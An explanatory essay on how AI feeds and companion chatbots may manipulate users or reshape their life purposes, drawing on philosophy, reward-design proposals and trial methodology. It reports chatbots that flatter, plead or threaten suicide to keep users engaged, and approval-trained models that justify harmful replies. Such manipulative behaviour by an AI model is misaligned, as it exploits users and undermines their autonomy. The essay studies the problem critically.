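*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* sets out four dimensions that a definition of manipulation might use (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and considers how researchers could measure each. It doesn't settle on one definition.

Researchers can find an incentive by drawing a diagram of what affects what during training. There is an incentive to change a user if a path runs from the system's actions, through the user's state of mind, to the system's reward. For Petra, the path would run from the posts she sees, through her interest in water, to her later replies. Drawing the diagram requires knowing the training data and how the company chooses between versions of the system, as well as the reward formula.

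By the paper's definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it has a mind. One proposed test requires that the system had other options, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. Researchers could also change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts. If an AI companion switched from pleading to flattery with users who found pleading off-putting, that would suggest its behaviour was more than a pattern learned from novels.

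Researchers can read the reasoning that some chatbots write out. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour, counts flattery as a manipulation strategy when the model's written reasoning shows that it is using flattery to advance a goal. This would miss some cases, because the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on user approval usually justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good.

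Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask people what they noticed, but people may be mistaken, and the question itself can prompt them to say they noticed something. The designers may not know how the system influences people either. A less direct method is to test whether people can predict what the system will do. If a user can't predict which posts will appear after she replies to one about water, she probably doesn't understand how the feed is influencing her. But she could understand it and still find it hard to stop using the feed.

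To establish harm, researchers have to compare what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. Comparing Petra in December with Petra in January isn't enough, because people also change for reasons unrelated to software. Many changes are good, so somebody also has to judge whether this one made her life worse. According to the paper, such judgements will often be politically contentious.

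The paper argues that manipulation probably has to be covert. On its account, people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. None of these categories fits well when a user recognises an app's plea to stay as a guilt trip, resents it and stays for ten more minutes. She hasn't agreed to the influence, but nobody has coerced her either, since she could close the app.

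### The system, its designers and the company

These questions about intent concern how to describe the software and don't settle who is responsible for what it does. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* argues that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe, however unpredictable those systems become.

Software can influence people without deserving blame for it. Petra could blame her feed, but that would achieve nothing unless somebody retrained it or switched it off.

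Designers choose the reward, the training data and the tests, and how far we should blame them depends partly on what they could have foreseen. The people who built Chai's reward model set out to lengthen conversations, so they could foresee that conversations would get longer. They might not have foreseen every way a chatbot could lengthen them. Marcia Baron's view of human manipulators is useful here, because she thinks that aiming to get someone to do what you want, while being reckless about how, can be enough for manipulation.

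The company sets its designers' goals and decides what to release. OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. That could be a poor decision even if nobody there intended to flatter users. Withdrawing the update within days counts in OpenAI's favour. If OpenAI had understood the problem and kept the update because people used ChatGPT more, carelessness would no longer have been an excuse.

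Some apps let users create characters, such as the companion that threatened suicide. Those users share responsibility for how the characters behave, but the company still supplies the model.

Noggle thought that outsiders could seldom prove manipulation, because they would have to know what the influencer believed was true, relevant and appropriate for the other person. This may be easier to establish for a company than for an individual, such as a sulking husband, because a company keeps test results, messages and records of why it chose one version over another.

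### Influence that nobody can avoid

Every feed has to put some post first, and every chatbot has to use some tone. If no way of presenting things to Petra is perfectly neutral, it may seem unfair to call any one of them manipulative.

The encyclopedia's answer is the example of a crowded underground train. Jones, on his way to a job interview, can't help bumping into people, but he deliberately bumps a rival for the job off the train just as the door closes. That some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse this. Similarly, X has to give replies some weight, even if that weight is zero, but it can still explain why it chose that weight.

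Non-rational influence doesn't have to be manipulative. Noggle describes a psychologist who uses conditioning to give a patient desires that fit what the patient already believes they have reason to do. This is therapy, even though it doesn't work by argument. If we called all deliberate influence manipulation, we would also have to condemn software that arranges mathematics exercises to help students learn more, since its purpose is to change what students believe.

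### Friends and religions

Petra may have joined the choir because a friend nagged her. Religions give people a purpose through music, ritual and the fear of letting others down, as well as through argument. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation and deception are common in human relationships and often benign, even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which may be impossible without some of both.

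Friends and religions can manipulate people too, and every account above applies to them. A sect that hides its aims from new recruits, for example, is using hidden influence. But a friend who talks Petra into singing will probably notice if she hates it, and cares whether she does, while a count of her replies doesn't distinguish enjoyment from misery. Susser and colleagues add that general social pressures, such as telling girls that they are unsuited to technical careers, aren't aimed at one person's particular weaknesses, and it is often hard to say who benefits from them, whereas online manipulation is aimed at individuals and it is easy to see who profits.

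Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against manipulation than we ordinarily apply to one another. For companion chatbots, the ordinary standards of friendship might be strict enough. Noggle thinks that genuine friends must give up manipulating each other, so a company that sells its chatbot as a friend can't easily defend manipulation by saying that advertisers do worse.

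A purpose is not suspect merely because it came from a machine. If a chatbot had truthfully told Petra in January that a better choir across town needed altos, and she had spent the year rehearsing with them, there would be little to object to.

### Consent by choosing the product

Nobody forced Petra to open the app, and she could have deleted it at any time. For some kinds of influence, this is a good defence against the charge of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of someone who asks a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. People can also consent to having their emotions played on, as they do at the theatre, and a user who creates a jealous vampire boyfriend chatbot knows roughly what she is getting.

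But people can consent only to what they know about. Petra opened a chatbot for help reading some test results, and agreed at most to an explanation of them. She didn't agree to replies chosen because people tend to approve of them, such as being told that hardly anyone else would have spotted the pattern. Even the woman with the vampire agreed only to a character, and that doesn't settle what he may do six months later when she says for the third time that she needs to sleep.

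A company could learn more about what its users accept by asking about their meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences and how those may change. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and take their answers into account in the feed. Meta could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of how their preferences have changed, though they might approve only because of that change. The paper notes that platforms have a conflict of interest. If a woman who spends 40 hours a month on Facebook says she would like to spend 10, Meta would have to give up three-quarters of her time on the site to respect her answer.

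## Whether a changed purpose can still be the user's own

In January Petra would have been dismayed to hear that she would give up the choir for a spreadsheet of water readings, but by December she would be just as dismayed to go back. Whether she thinks the change was good for her depends on when we ask, because her values, or at least her priorities among them, have changed. Trusting her later answer because she knows more by then is risky, since a system that had manipulated her might also have led her to approve. But if we always trusted the earlier answer, we would have to say that teenagers are never right to change their minds.

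Deciding whether a system manipulated someone doesn't settle this. A man whose friend tricked him into his first rehearsal may still be singing thirty years later, and nobody would say the singing isn't his. Two more invented users will help:

- Ines sells commercial insurance. She watches a video of volunteers hauling a fridge out of a river, and her feed shows her more like it. Two years later she resigns to organise volunteers for a river charity, at half the pay.
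- Walter, a widower, used to play cards with three friends every Thursday. After a hip operation he starts talking to a companion chatbot called Rosa. When he can walk again he doesn't go back to the cards, and he lets the friendships lapse.

Both say they are better off, and both mean it.

### The poet who would hate being a poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would be averse to that life and score it at −10 at every time step.

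After his conversion, Bob was pleased with what the system had done to him. Derek ends up objecting to what his assistant did, even though it did exactly what he had most wanted.

Derek may know that he will be miserable and think the poems are worth it. We therefore can't assume that he has misjudged himself, or that the assistant should instead serve the wishes he would have if he knew better. But Wolf's account of meaning doesn't clearly support him, because it requires a person to love the activity as well as to be right about its worth, and the later Derek doesn't love it.

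### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might give a system whose user can change. Each objective is a rule about whose judgement counts. The table shows how the best policy under each rule affects Derek and Bob, assuming Bob starts with no taste for conspiracy theories.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
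| Final reward | The person at the end, judging the whole period | Converts him | Makes him a poet, then stops at the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each moment without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they would have changed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
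| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, which somebody has picked as the right one | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward lets the system change a person in any way that the last version of that person approves of. It sounds sensible because people often understand their lives better in hindsight. Converting Bob pays off at the first step under final reward, rather than only from the third as under real-time reward. Derek's result is stranger, because the best policy encourages him at every step except the last. He then gives up poetry and his old ambition returns, so the self who scores the whole period approves of the years he hated while living them.

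Natural shifts reward lets a person's judgement develop, so it avoids locking Bob into whatever he wanted first. But it can still favour influencing the user. Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet without the assistant, so this objective has the assistant push him into becoming one. It also does not reward helping people become better judges than they would have been without the assistant. Constrained real-time reward protects Derek by forbidding the assistant to change how his preferences would have developed. That would also forbid a therapy chatbot from helping a patient think differently, which is its purpose.

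Myopic reward counts only the next step, so it permits any influence that increases reward immediately, such as clickbait. Privileged reward works if somebody has picked the right version of the person, but choosing that version was the original problem. Even if the choice is good, the person may not stay that way. For example, the assistant that serves the ambitious Derek turns him into the unhappy Derek.

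ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The letters stand for "unambiguous desirability", which a policy has if it meets this condition:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop), for every θ

Here π is the policy, π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, and EU_θ is the expected total reward, as scored by the person in cognitive state θ. Every version of the person that could arise must judge the policy at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system chooses one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another.

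The condition extends a test that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for nudges: the person should agree, both before and after, that the nudge is beneficial. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had asked only for agreement afterwards, which a manipulator can arrange. But the stricter test lets either the earlier or the later self veto any influence. If Ines, when she sold insurance, would have rated the loss of half her salary badly enough, then under this test the feed should never have shown her the river, however glad she is now.

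Because Diana's example has the same numbers as Bob's, any rule that uses only the numbers must treat converting Bob and nudging Diana off the couch the same way. Telling them apart requires an account of what makes one change legitimate and the other not. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort in people's ability to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it. Philosophers have proposed at least four standards that might separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

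### Wanting what one wants

Harry Frankfurt's standard depends on how a person's desires fit together now. People have first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires about those desires, such as wishing they didn't want one. According to Frankfurt, people act freely when the desire that moves them is one they want to be moved by. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) illustrates this with two addicts who both give in to the same craving. The unwilling addict wishes he didn't have the craving, so it isn't fully his own, while the willing addict endorses it.

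Ines passes easily, because she wants to do the river work and is glad that she wants to. Walter passes too, as long as he is content to prefer Rosa. He would fail if he opened the app each evening wishing he still wanted to see his friends.

Many phone users seem to be in that second position. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, describes an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set hard-to-override limits on their own screen time. Most participants (78%) set binding limits and kept them to the final weeks, and the option cut average screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The experiment measured how much people used their phones and how much they wanted to, but not their purposes. Brown argues that feeds widen the gap between actual and desired use by design, because they learn from behaviour that doesn't reveal second-order desires.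 Someone who stops on a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, may think such videos a waste of time, or may have looked up because a spouse was talking.

The main objection to Frankfurt is that influence can shape second-order desires too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, last major revision 2025) points out that if someone has been manipulated or oppressed, their judgements about themselves may be just as tainted as their everyday choices. Suppose Rosa tells Walter every evening that he was wise to stop wasting his Thursdays. His approval of his preference then has the same source as the preference. We could ask whether he approves of his approval, but Rosa may have influenced that too, and the same problem arises at every higher level.

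The standard can also be too strict. Many people wish they were less stubborn, but they are still fully themselves when they refuse to give way.

### Accepting how the change came about

John Christman also considers the person's history. Roughly, a desire is someone's own if they would not reject how they came to have it if they looked at that process clearly. The process itself must not be distorting their view of it.

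If Ines saw a complete record of what her feed showed her and why, she might not mind. She had to hear about the charity somehow, and a poster in the library would have done as well. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* raises the possibility that online recommendations threaten autonomy no more than word of mouth does. But if Ines had just lost her father, and the record also showed that the feed chose river rescues because recently bereaved people watched them for longest, she might want to reconsider the resignation. She might also still not mind.

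Walter's record might show that Rosa sounded hurt whenever he mentioned cards, and that the company kept this behaviour because it brought users back. If he says he would never have put up with that from a person, his preference fails Christman's test, even though it passed Frankfurt's. If he says he doesn't mind, we need to know whether he talked it over with Rosa first.

This standard suits feeds and chatbots better than Frankfurt's because it depends on the process, which companies often keep records of. Its weakness is that people can reject the history of something they rightly love. A concert pianist may be appalled at how her mother made her practise and still feel that the piano is the centre of her life. Christman's test seems to imply that her love of the piano isn't her own.

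### Preferences that shrink to fit

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* uses the story to describe "adaptive preferences", which people form unintentionally because something they wanted is out of reach. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. For example, a man who loses his sight and sets out to learn to love radio plays is not deceiving himself.

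Walter is much like the fox. He couldn't get to the card game for three months, and during that time he decided his friends were dull. Ines is different because she could have stayed in insurance. But her feed may have narrowed her view in another way. If it showed her one river charity four hundred times and never showed her a hospice or a night school, she chose freely, but from very few options.

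Elster's account also suggests a test, because a preference formed for lack of other options tends to reverse when those options return, while one learned from experience tends to last. Walter's hip has healed and he still prefers Rosa, which is slight evidence that the preference is his own. But his friends may have stopped inviting him, in which case the option hasn't really come back. The evidence would be stronger if they had picked him up every Thursday for two months and he had then chosen to stay at home.

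Elster's standard gives few grounds for objecting to a system that adds to people's options. The system let Petra discuss water chemistry at eleven at night, which she had never been able to do before, and the choir was still open to her.

### Growing into a value

All three standards are hard to apply to changes that a person can't understand in advance. L. A. Paul, whose 2014 book made "transformative experience" a standard term, uses the example of having a first child. Nobody can know what it will be like for them until they do it, and doing it may change what they care about. So they can't choose in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one they prefer. Paul suggests that they can instead ask whether they want to find out what the new life is like and who they would become.

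Ines could have asked herself that. It is less clear when Walter could have, because over a long series of evenings he never faced a choice between Rosa and his friends.

Agnes Callard argues that people can change their values rationally by working at it gradually, which she calls aspiration. Carroll and colleagues misleadingly cite her alongside Paul as holding that decisions which change the self have no rational basis. A student who takes a music course may not yet hear what is good in a symphony, but she suspects that she is missing something and keeps listening to find out. She acts for a reason that she knows she only partly grasps. On this view, we can ask whether the person was trying to see something and came to see it, without having to choose the earlier or the later self as judge.

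If Ines went to her first volunteer day mostly for the exercise, was bored by the talk about silt, and asked the older volunteers what they saw in it until she began to see it too, her feed only introduced her to something she went on to learn for herself. If she just watched more and more videos until insurance seemed pointless, she did much less to make the purpose hers.

Walter's case looks weaker by this standard. People can aspire to be better friends, but they learn how from people who get bored, take offence and need help. Companion chatbots attract users partly because they are always available and don't judge, but they respond from within the user's own perspective. Another person sees the user from outside, and Schiller and colleagues think that being seen in this way, shame included, helps to form a self. Still, a shy man might use Rosa to practise the conversations he hopes to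 have with his neighbours, and that would be aspiration.

Callard's standard runs into difficulty because people can aspire to things that aren't there. A recruit to a sect also feels that he only partly understands, and the leaders assure him that he will understand more later. A chatbot could tell Petra that she is just beginning to see the pattern, and she would work at it as hard as any music student. The standard distinguishes her from the student only if we can say that the symphony is good and the pattern isn't real, so we again need Wolf's requirement that the thing be worth loving.

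### What people learn about themselves from a feed

The four standards rest on the assumption that people know what they want. Brown argues that feeds affect this knowledge too. On Brown's account, being authentic involves acting on the desires one endorses and understanding oneself well enough to know what they are. Feeds can make it harder for people to act on those desires while helping them understand themselves.

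Brown's main example is Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties. He notices that his feed is full of posts aimed at LGBTQ+ people, concludes that his own behaviour must resemble theirs, and begins to explore a side of himself that had faded from his daily life. Something similar happened to the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes.

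But users can misread their feeds. Farah, another of Brown's invented characters, considers herself a progressive Muslim. Her feed shows her posts for conservative Muslim women, so she decides that she must be behaving like one and cuts down contact with her conservative relatives. She may be seeing the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London where many Muslims live. If so, she has distanced herself from her family to overcome a trait she doesn't have. Ines could make the same mistake if she took a feed full of rivers as proof that she had always been an environmentalist, when all she had done was stop once to look at a fridge.

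Casey Doyle, another philosopher, objects to learning about one's own mind from algorithms at all, because they generalise from what similar people do, and it is up to each person to settle what they believe and want. Brown replies that the feed only prompts Hao to ask a question, which he answers himself. Brown would like feeds to show what "users like you" is based on, so that Farah could find out whether it was her behaviour or her postcode.

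Giving users more control would help them act on the desires they endorse, but it could also make such discoveries less likely. If House had told Spotify exactly what to play, she would probably never have asked for the playlist that set her thinking. As a compromise, Brown suggests that the system tell users which group it has matched them with and ask whether they want more of the same.

Schiller and colleagues worry that as assistants get better at predicting people, an assistant might keep feeding a person's existing preferences, because a stable person is easier to predict. That would make it harder for the person to notice that they want something different. Or the assistant might learn to exploit how changeable people are, and keep adapting to hold their attention. Schiller and colleagues suspect that the most profitable approach would mix the two. Their argument is philosophical,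 and they tested neither prediction.

### Asking people how they want to change

If neither the earlier nor the later self is a neutral judge, a system could at least ask people in advance what kinds of change they would welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that no purely causal fix will do, because some users want a recommender to change them. They distinguish several kinds of meta-preference:

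- A person can like or dislike having a preference. Someone who enjoys a film and wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure.
- A person can want to have a different preference in future. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them.
- A person can care about what does the changing. Most people are happy to change through experience or study, and unhappy to change because somebody manipulated them.

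A recommender that could predict its effects might ask users for consent before showing them something, much as film classifications warn viewers about what is coming. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred and let them disagree.

In the week after his operation, Walter might have told the app that he wanted company until he could walk, and that after that it should urge him to go out on Thursdays. If the app followed his request, it would keep reminding him about cards in the spring. But a company that had tuned the app for return visits would have a strong incentive to let the request lapse.

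Ashton and Franklin concede the obvious objection that systems can shift meta-preferences too. A recommender might first change what users want to want, and then change their preferences with their full consent. They say nobody knows how easy this would be. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but they cite philosophical work for this, and they accept that an event such as a chronic illness can change them.

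Carroll and colleagues summarise a partial answer from the economist David George. Second-order preferences can still serve as a standard as long as they don't change in step with first-order ones. If Walter has come to prefer Rosa but still wishes that something would get him out on Thursdays, that wish is a reason to think the change has gone wrong. If both preferences have shifted together, we can't use George's method to judge the change. Rosa could have changed Walter's second-order preferences too, but a wholehearted change like Ines's would look the same.

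Suppose that in April Walter tells the app to stop mentioning cards. If the app ignored him, an instruction he gave when he was just out of hospital would bind him permanently, even though he is now healthy. Bob suffered the same lock-in when only his first preferences counted. But if the app obeyed at once, the original instruction would be nearly worthless. The app could instead let him cancel the instruction after two weeks without Rosa. He still wouldn't be a neutral judge of his own change, but he would have decided without the chatbot's help.

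## How a change in purpose could be detected and traced to a system

We would have to establish that Petra's purpose changed, and that the system changed it, before deciding whether her new purpose is her own or whether the system manipulated her into it. Researchers would need to measure the change and compare it with how similar people changed without the system, or with a different version of it. Showing that a chatbot flatters its users would not be enough, because a flattering chatbot may change nobody's purpose. Researchers would then need to work out which of the system's behaviours made the difference and whether those behaviours were manipulative, since an honest chatbot may also change many people's purposes.

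### Questionnaires on meaning, purpose and values

Studies of meaning and social media use usually use the Meaning in Life Questionnaire, which has five statements on the presence of meaning and five on the search for it. People rate each statement from 1 (absolutely untrue) to 7 (absolutely true), so the presence and search scores can each range from 5 to 35.

*The Meaning in Life Questionnaire* (Steger, Frazier and colleagues, 2006) leaves out statements about positive or negative feelings because older scales mixed up meaning with mood. Those scales included statements about feeling really good about one's life or having seriously thought of suicide, so a feed that merely put people in a bad mood could lower their scores.

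Answers to the statements within each half of the questionnaire are largely consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.82 and 0.87 in the original American samples, according to *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire*.

Scores are less stable over longer periods. *Stability and Specificity of Meaning in Life and Life Satisfaction* (Steger and Kashdan, 2007) reports that scores taken a month apart had correlations of 0.70 for presence and 0.73 for search. Among 82 American students retested after about 13 months, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.50. Some of the students' lives had presumably changed, and some of the difference was probably noise.

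This makes it hard to detect a change in one person. The students' presence scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, so with a correlation of 0.70, the difference between one person's two scores would have a standard deviation of about 3.9 points even if nothing important had happened in between. Petra's score would have to move by nearly 8 points in a month to stand out clearly from ordinary variation. Researchers can detect much smaller changes in the average of a large group.

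The questionnaire also lets people apply their own idea of meaning, which is fair to people with different beliefs, but the score doesn't show what gives their lives meaning. Someone who left a choir and took up a conspiracy theory could get the same score before and after. The scale of purposes in *Educating the whole person* would help, because people rate how far each of 17 life goals is the purpose of their life.

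A high search score also doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. Students who searched more for meaning tended to report having slightly less of it in Steger and Kashdan's American sample (a correlation of −0.25), but much more of it in *Positive childhood experiences and life satisfaction among Chinese college students* (0.72).

The Claremont Purpose Scale is narrower. Its 12 questions cover how clear people are about what makes their life meaningful, how hard they are working towards long-term aims, and whether they want to contribute to something beyond themselves. Xie, Ratner and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing validity and measurement invariance of the Claremont Purpose Scale among adolescents*, tested it on 587 young people in the United States. They found good overall reliability (0.85), but the questions about contributing to the wider world were the least closely related to the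 rest, so a single total could mislead. Petra would probably score highly on all three parts, since she works on the water project every evening and thinks the whole town will benefit. Her December answers would not show that she had dropped two other aims.

Researchers often measure values with Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it important never to break rules, and say how much each person is like them. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the revised version on 53,472 people. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most of them. Researchers could use it to find out whether a system had made people care more about achievement and less about tradition. It would probably miss what happened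 to Petra, whose purpose changed while her values stayed much the same.

### Time given to long-held aims

Researchers would learn more from Petra's attendance at choir practice than from any of these scores. At the start of a study, they could ask people to name up to three aims they have had for at least a year and how many hours a week they give to each. They could ask again every few months and, with permission, check the answers against rehearsal registers or exam entries.

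Some of the questions needed to detect a change in purpose already exist. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), a trial of an AI career coach, 517 participants each set three goals and rated how committed they were and how much each goal felt like their own. The researchers also measured their progress.

Short daily surveys could show what people did with the time instead. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Participants reported each day how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising and working.

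A person may spend less time on an aim because they have achieved it, had a baby or found something better, as Ines did. Researchers should ask why the person is spending less time on it. They should also ask people at the start which aims they would be sorry to lose. Petra might have said in January that she would hate to give up the choir but wanted the qualification only for the money. Her answer would show what she valued before the chatbot could have influenced her, though it wouldn't settle whether she was right to leave the choir.

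### Experiments that have come close

The closest thing to an experiment on meaning in life is a trial of a chatbot for career reflection, reported in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026). The larger of the paper's two studies recruited 277 young adults to spend four days thinking about their career goals, either by talking to a chatbot built on GPT-4o or by answering nearly identical questions in writing. Those who used the chatbot ended with slightly lower "eudaimonic wellbeing", the sense that one's life has purpose and meaning (a standardised effect of −0.08), and were a little less committed to their career plans.

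This study compared conversation with writing, but did not compare an engagement-optimised chatbot with another kind. The chatbot's designers wanted people to finish a four-day programme rather than keep coming back.

Other experiments have asked about meaning without testing whether it changed. The Facebook trial in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* averaged answers to eight questions on mood and life satisfaction into one wellbeing score, and only one of the questions asked about fulfilment. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) gave people the presence half of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire before a 15-minute chat with a Replika companion. They used the score to test whether people with more meaning in their lives judged the companion differently, not to measure whether the chat changed that meaning.

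None of these experiments randomly assigned people to more and less engagement-optimised versions of a system and then measured the effect on meaning.

### Choosing the comparison

Comparing people before and after they use a system can mislead. In a six-week trial of Flourish, the wellness app that never tried to keep people talking when they said goodbye, one measure of good mood declined in the control group, and using the app protected people against that decline. Looking only at the app's users would have missed this benefit, which *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) calls "buffering". Petra's sense of purpose might have collapsed after her son left even if she had never opened a feed.

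The right comparison depends on the question. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) criticises an earlier chatbot trial for having no group that abstained from chatbots. Such a group would help to show whether people are better off without them. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the control group played word games, which controls for the effect of having a daily task. But neither comparison isolates engagement optimisation, because people who don't use a chatbot go without both its messages urging them to stay and its help with tasks such as spreadsheets.

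To isolate the effect of optimising for engagement, a company could randomly assign people to two versions of the same product. One group would get the ordinary version. The other would get an identical app with the same basic chatbot or pool of posts, but the company would not use clicks, session length or return visits to train this version or choose between updates. Instead, the company could use people's judgement, a month later, of whether they had spent their time well.

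The second version would influence people too, so the trial would only compare two kinds of influence. The trial should also include people new to the product. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's algorithm on changed some opinions but switching it off didn't change them back, so a trial on long-standing users could miss an effect from years ago.

### How many people a trial would need

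The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

Here d is the effect researchers want to detect, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between people's starting and final scores. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning it would detect a real effect of size d four times out of five.

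| Effect (standard deviations) | Without a starting score | r = 0.70, as after one month | r = 0.41, as after 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 90 | 145 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 800 | 1,310 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 3,200 | 5,220 |

Measuring people's scores at the start reduces the number of people needed, because it accounts for some of the existing differences between them. This helps less in a longer trial, since scores drift. A trial must also start with more people than the table gives, because some will leave. A fifth of Zhao and colleagues' participants dropped out, and at that rate a one-month trial would need to start with about 1,000 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.1.

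An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is half a point on the presence scale, equivalent to half the participants moving one answer by one step. Expecting a much larger effect may be too optimistic. *Am I Happier Without You?*, which combines the results of randomised trials, found that taking a break from social media improved wellbeing by about 0.23 standard deviations. Switching between two versions of a feed probably has a smaller effect than giving up the feed. Zhao and colleagues designed their trial to detect effects of 0.3. They found a fall of 0.10 in loneliness, but a trial of that size can easily miss such a small effect, and is likely to exaggerate any it does find.

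Small effects matter because the systems have so many users. Suppose purpose scores follow a bell curve and the 6.7% of people who score more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average are in serious difficulty. If everyone's score falls by 0.05 standard deviations, that share rises to about 7.35%, or about 6.7 million more people for every billion users.

If that average fall came entirely from one person in twenty dropping by a full standard deviation, about 12 million more people per billion would be below the cutoff. The cutoff is arbitrary, and people just below it are hardly worse off than people just above it. An average rise of 0.05 standard deviations would likewise move millions of people above the cutoff.

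### How a trial could go wrong

Effects can fade or appear late. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the groups didn't differ significantly in how competent or autonomous they felt at the end. But two weeks after participants were free to use AI again, those who had gone without it for longer reported feeling more competent and autonomous than the others. A trial that measures sense of purpose should therefore run for at least a year and keep surveying participants after everyone has moved to the same version. Researchers should also say in advance which results matter most, because checking more outcomes and dates makes a chance finding more likely.

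People may also change what they mean by their answers. In January Petra might have rated her sense of purpose 5 out of 7, thinking of the choir and her course. By December she might think that a real purpose takes up every evening, and that she deserved only a 3 in January. If she gives herself a 6 in December, the survey will show a rise of one point, although by her new standard she has risen by three. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because one version may shift people's standards more than the other.

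Researchers could check whether participants' standards for a purposeful life have changed by describing the same invented people in each survey, such as a retired teacher who gardens and sees her grandchildren, and asking participants to rate how purposeful each one's life is. If Petra gives the teacher a 6 in January and a 3 in December, her standard has changed. Asking her in December to rate again how purposeful her own life was in January would be easier, but by then she might remember January as emptier than it was.

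Uneven dropout can create an apparent effect where none exists. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 85.9% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks finished, compared with 74.3% of those who gave it up for a day. Suppose two versions of a feed have identical effects, but 26 in every 100 people leave one group and 14 leave the other. If the 12 extra leavers would have scored half a standard deviation below average, the people remaining in their group will score about 0.08 standard deviations higher than those in the other group, which is nearly as large as the effect researchers are trying to detect. Researchers should therefore keep surveying people who stop using the product, and pay them to answer. Otherwise they might lose touch with the people whose lives have changed most.

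The ordinary version can also affect people who don't have it. If Petra sends her water posts to a friend in the other group, the friend may take up the cause too, which would make the two versions' effects look more alike. If the effect is 0.1 and a quarter of it reaches the comparison group, the measured difference is only 0.075, and the trial needs almost 80% more people to detect it. Assigning whole towns or groups of friends to the same version would reduce this problem but require more people. Some of the problem would remain, because most people who post on a feed will go on writing whatever the ordinary algorithm rewards, and both groups will read it.

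### Finding the behaviour responsible

A difference between two versions doesn't show which part of the system caused it. Nepal and colleagues tried to find out what had made the career chatbot's users less sure of their plans. They used language models, checked against human coders, to label all 17,930 messages in the trial. They then compared the chatbot's behaviour with users' answers to the final survey.

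Pressure to decide was a more plausible cause of users' doubt about their careers than flattery. When a user declined to choose between options, the chatbot nearly always asked again, whereas people using the written form saw the question only once. The people the chatbot asked most often to decide ended with the most doubt. The chatbot praised some people in a quarter of its messages and others in three-quarters, but the heavily praised were no worse off once the researchers accounted for how doubtful people had been at the start.

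Even so, this was the only one of 32 such links to remain significant after correction for multiple tests, and the demands may have resulted from users' indecision rather than caused it. An undecided person gives the chatbot more reasons to ask again and is also more likely to have doubts later. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign the demands at random. The link also concerned career doubts, not a lower sense of purpose and meaning.

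A second trial could settle the matter by randomly varying the behaviour itself, so that half the chatbots accept "I don't know" and half ask again. Kirk and colleagues did this with warmth, randomly assigning people to chatbots with different levels of it. Researchers could also vary several features at once, for example by switching praise, memory and follow-up questions on or off independently. This would produce eight versions of the chatbot, but each feature would be on for half the participants, so researchers could estimate its average effect from the whole sample.

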